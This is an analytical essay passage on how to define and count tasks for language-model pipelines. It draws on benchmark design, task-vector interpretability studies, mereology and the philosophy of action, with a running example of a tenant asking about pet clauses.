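Some of the verdicts are hard to justify by logic alone. Alam separates "both" from "either" because they select different items before the count, but treats "largest" and "smallest" spread as one task because they come from the same candidates. Yet each pair differs only by a reversal of the inputs and the result. The smallest of several numbers is minus the largest of their negatives, and the number of letters about both pets and noise is the total minus the number that lack at least one of those topics. A designer could therefore make "both or either" a setting of one program, as Alam does with "largest or smallest". This objection is not in *Trace*, but Alam concedes that task boundaries can involve judgement.

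Training on the collection raised two models' average scores on 24 outside benchmarks by 3.5 and 4.1 points. Alam did not test the same material with different task boundaries, so the gains are evidence that the training data is useful, but they don't establish whether the rule for drawing those boundaries helped.

### Computation shared inside a model

Researchers who study the inside of models have proposed a different test, which is how much of a model's computation two tasks share. One way to measure this is to train a model on task A, then briefly on task B, and compare its errors on B with those of a model that trained on B throughout. Let $L_0$ be the average error on B before any of this training, $L_A$ the error after training mostly on A, and $L_B$ the error after training only on B. The distance between the tasks is then

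$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{L_0 - L_A}{L_0 - L_B}.$$

If the error falls from 2.0 to 1.4 with training on A and to 1.0 with training on B, the distance is 0.4. It would be zero if training on A helped as much as training on B. Researchers could also disable parts of a model and see which tasks get worse together, or compare how training on each task would change the weights, though these three measures may disagree.

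A distance is a matter of degree, so counting tasks requires a cut-off. Suppose one model did all three stages of the tenant's request, with a distance of 0.2 between writing queries and finding clauses, and 0.4 between either of these and writing the answer. A cut-off of 0.1 gives three tasks, 0.3 gives two and 0.5 gives one. Measuring the distance also requires a set of inputs for each task, and choosing those sets already involves grouping inputs into tasks. The test cannot be applied to the second stage of the original pipeline, because a search engine does that stage.

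Researchers who study task vectors look for a task at a particular place in a model. They give the model a prompt with several examples and record its internal state at the last token before the answer as a list of numbers, called the task vector. They then insert this vector into the same model while it processes a new question without examples. If the model now does the task, the vector must have carried the information that the examples supplied.

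Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, applied this to Google's Gemma 3 models. They also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal state which of 14 tasks it was doing. Once the prompt had given one full example, the classifiers succeeded at nearly every position tested, but vectors that could transfer the task existed almost only at the token just before an answer. Where in the prompt the task appears to be present therefore depends on which measure is used.

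Vectors also varied in how much of the output they covered. When the prompt asked for several different kinds of output, such as an antonym for one word and something else for the next, the vector usually restored only the first. On some tasks that repeated one operation or worked on a whole list, a single vector covered the entire answer. The commas between answers held some of the information about later subtasks, but vectors from the commas alone did not restore the full ability. The antonym vector also differed slightly depending on whether finding the antonym was the whole task or the first step of a longer one, though some of this difference may come from the other words in the prompt.

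Li, Campbell and colleagues are cautious about concluding that a model divides mixed requests into separate tasks, as a pipeline does. They changed one token at one layer at a time, so they could have missed a task spread over many tokens or layers, and they mostly used simple tasks with one-word answers. Their vectors also failed to transfer two counting tasks that the models could learn from examples.

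Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a reason why a single vector can fall short. In their simplified mathematical model, a task vector works like one worked example. The rule $W$ that it conveys can produce only multiples of one fixed direction. Suppose the task is to turn $x$ into $y$ and also $y$ back into $x$. Both must then lie along that direction, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$, and

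$$x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x.$$

Hence $c$ is 1 or −1, and the vector can only copy its input or reverse its sign.

They tested the prediction on Llama-7B. With ten examples in the prompt, the model could change lower-case letters to capitals, capitals to lower case, or each letter to the opposite case, all with 100 per cent accuracy. With a task vector, it scored 91 and 99 per cent on the one-way tasks but 55 per cent on the two-way task, where it usually produced the right letter but chose the case at random. Accuracy also fell on other two-way tasks, such as switching between singular and plural. It fell much less on copying and antonyms, which resemble the two exceptions in the derivation.

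Swapping case counts as one task if a task is defined by what Llama-7B can do with a prompt, but as two if it is defined by what one vector can carry. The second count may reflect the limits of the method more than any division inside the model.

### Whoever assigns, checks or pays

In an office, people usually set the boundaries of a task by agreement. If the housing association pays a contractor for each answered question, the tenant's request is one task, whatever the contractor's software does. If a lawyer has to approve the clauses before anyone writes to the tenant, there are two tasks, because a check can mark a boundary, as it does in the chaining model. OpenAI charges by the token, so its bill doesn't include a count of tasks.

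Defining a task by convention looks more arbitrary than the other accounts, but they also require someone to make a choice. Developers choose the criteria for an output, Alam chose which details may vary within a task, and anyone who measures shared computation has to choose a cut-off. However, a contract that calls the three stages one task changes only what the association puts in its report, not how often the tenant gets the right answer.

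### A subtask of a subtask

All five accounts allow tasks to have parts. Mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, provides exact terms for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003), most theories in the field accept three principles:

- Everything is part of itself (reflexivity). A *proper* part is one that is not the whole thing.
- Any part of a part of something is also part of that thing (transitivity).
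- No two different things are parts of each other (antisymmetry).

Ordinary uses of "part" seem to violate the second principle. A handle is part of a door and the door is part of a house, but people would hardly call the handle part of the house. A player's fingers are part of her and she is part of a team, but her fingers are not part of the team. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also favours, is that these examples use "part" in a narrower sense. The handle is not a *functional* part of the house, and the fingers are not *direct* parts of the team. These narrower relations can fail to be transitive even if plain parthood is transitive.

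"Subtask" is also a narrower term than "part", so the answer depends on what condition it adds. Suppose a subtask is a part with its own input, output and standard of success. Then correcting the tenant's spelling is a subtask of writing the queries, which is a subtask of answering her. Correcting her spelling is also a subtask of answering her, because it keeps its own input, output and standard within that larger task. The subtask relation is transitive under this definition because the added condition depends only on the part.

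Suppose a subtask is a part that whoever is responsible for the larger task has assigned. The association assigns query writing to a contractor, who assigns spelling correction to a student. Spelling correction is then a subtask of query writing, but not of the association's larger task, because the association didn't assign it. Transitivity fails because the added condition concerns the relation between the part and the whole. This distinction applies the encyclopedia's reply, and it implies that a task can have different subtasks under the evaluation account and the convention account.

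Reuse also complicates counting, because a function that runs several times can be counted once or once per use. Philosophers disagree about a similar question, whether one thing can be part of another more than once, as the letter "e" seems to be in "mereology". In Khot and colleagues' example with "Jack Ryan", the same splitting function ran three times. A programmer who wants to know how many prompts to maintain should count it once. Someone who wants to predict reliability should count three uses, because each can fail separately.

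Antisymmetry holds for each run of a function that calls itself, though it seems to fail for the function. Khot and colleagues' list-reversing function contains itself only in the sense that its prompt refers to it. When it runs, reversing four items includes reversing two of them, but reversing those two does not include reversing all four.

### The same steps in two tasks

Philosophers also disagree about the uniqueness of sums, that is, whether the same parts can make up more than one whole (Forrest, 1998, *Mereology*). The same prompt-defined functions fairly clearly can make up more than one pipeline, because order matters. Adding 3 to 5 and doubling the result gives 16, while doubling 5 and then adding 3 gives 13. The housing association's pipeline could likewise search first and answer from what it finds, or draft an answer first and search for clauses that support it. The second arrangement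 might find support for a wrong draft and miss the clause that contradicts it.

A difference in purpose can be enough to make two tasks even when the order is the same. Suppose a pipeline finds all the clauses about pets and summarises them, once for the tenant and once for a lawyer who is auditing the agreement. The tenant needs the rule that applies to her dog, but the lawyer needs every clause, so a summary that leaves out the clauses about fish succeeds for the tenant and fails for the lawyer. These are two tasks under both the evaluation account and Alam's rule, since the scoring differs. If the prompts are identical, the model's computation is the same in both cases, so they are one task under an account based on shared computation.

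Judging from the examples, a list of steps fully specifies a task only if it includes their order and the standard for the result.

### Whether any two prompts make a task

*Composition* (Korman and Carmichael, 2015) describes the special composition question, which asks when several objects together make up a further object. One answer is that they always do, so that a shoe in Paris and a spoon in Lima compose something. The usual argument for this answer is that if only some collections composed a further object, there would be borderline cases, and then it would be vague how many things exist. Many philosophers find that hard to accept.

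The formal definition that Li, Hou and colleagues use is just as permissive. Let $\tau_2$ turn a text $p$ into an intermediate text $m$, and let $\tau_1$ turn $m$ into a response $r$. The combined task, written $\tau_1 \circ \tau_2$, gives the response $r$ with probability

$$P(r \mid p) = \sum_m P_1(r \mid m)\,P_2(m \mid p).$$

Every such combination counts as a task, and so does any combination of combinations. Grouping the steps differently doesn't change the task, so a pipeline of three steps is the same task whether one treats the first two or the last two as a unit.

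Suppose a search finds the pet clause 90 per cent of the time and a parking clause otherwise. The next call gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time from the pet clause and, by luck, 10 per cent of the time from the parking clause. The combined task gives the right answer with probability $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.865$. Multiplying the two step accuracies gives 0.855 because it leaves out the lucky answers. The formula also assumes that the intermediate text contains everything the second call needs, which in the tenant's pipeline includes her question as well as the clauses.

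Under the evaluation account, prompts that do not feed into each other can also form a single task. For example, one prompt could answer the tenant while another writes a poem about the weather. Together they turn a pair of inputs into a pair of outputs, and an evaluator can require both outputs to be good. METR's rule against bundles of independent work would exclude these two prompts as a single task.

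So any two prompts together make a task in the permissive sense, and a useful definition has to add some restriction. The argument from vagueness is not a serious obstacle to adding one, at least if we count tasks for practical purposes rather than to establish what exists. Two calls can be a borderline case of one task, just as two neighbouring villages can be a borderline case of one town.

### One call under several descriptions

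In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a man moves his arm, operates a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. He does each by doing the one before it. Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that he performs one action with four descriptions, while Alvin Goldman held that he performs four actions, each generating the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same question of how to count actions for a person who moves her head to signal agreement or to shake off an insect.

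Some positions fall between Davidson's and Goldman's. *Actions and Events* (1975) counts two acts when one causes the other, but not when they are related in the other ways Goldman listed. Poisoning people by pumping water would then be a separate act from the pumping, but signalling agreement by nodding would not be separate from the nodding. *Counting Actions* names Judith Thomson's view as a third basic position. On such views, roughly, the poisoning is a larger event that includes the arm movement and its effects.

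These philosophers were writing about people who act intentionally, and Davidson tied action to intention, so a language model call may not be an action in their sense. The dispute is still a useful analogy. When the last call in the pipeline writes "Yes, with written consent", it applies a clause, answers the tenant and closes her request. This is one event by Davidson's way of counting and three by Goldman's.

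Reliability depends on the number of events. Suppose the call applies the clause correctly 90 per cent of the time, and whenever it does, it also satisfies the other two descriptions. Treating the three descriptions as independent steps would give $0.9^3$, or about 73 per cent, but the actual figure is still 90 per cent because the second and third conditional probabilities in the chain rule are both 1.

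Whether a call succeeds depends on how its task is described. If a newer policy has replaced the clause, the call can succeed at applying the clause it received and fail at answering the tenant. A programmer can count calls as Davidson would and standards roughly as Goldman would, and say that one call failed at one task and succeeded at another. This combination is a proposal for software and does not settle the dispute about human action.

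### Conflicting counts

The table applies three of the accounts to pairs of jobs. Its conclusions are inferences, and those about shared computation would need to be confirmed by measurement.

| Pair of jobs | Judged outputs | Alam's rule | Shared computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about keeping a dog and keeping a cat | One task | One | Probably one |
| The dog question answered from a tenancy agreement and from a spreadsheet of rules | One, if the definition covers both sources | Two | Unknown without measurement |
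| The same summary prompt for a tenant and for a lawyer | Two | Two | One |
| Changing letters to capitals and changing them back | One, if the job is to swap case | One, if one program swaps case | Two, if a task has to fit in one vector |

For a programmer building or repairing a pipeline, the most useful task boundaries are those where someone can judge an output, because a test can find a fault there. The idea that prompts locate tasks the model has already learned helps earlier, when the programmer is deciding how finely to divide the work for a given model. A strict rule such as Alam's suits benchmarks, which need a stable unit for sampling and averaging. It suits debugging less well, because two tasks that differ only in their source documents may fail for the same reason.

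For interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, shared computation is the obvious basis for counting tasks, even though the other accounts are easier to apply. A researcher who wants to remove one ability from a model without harming another has to know how much computation the two share, and can't learn this from whether a benchmark or contract lists them separately.

Forecasters need a way of counting tasks that stays the same over time, which favours a fixed convention such as METR's human working time. Suppose an employee of the housing association has four tasks: writing queries, finding clauses, writing answers and visiting flats. AI can do the first three, or 75 per cent of the list. Later a single model call answers questions directly, and the association shortens its list to answering questions and visiting flats. AI can now do 50 per cent of the tasks, although it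 has lost no ability. A forecaster comparing the two periods must keep using the old list, even after the association has stopped dividing the work that way.
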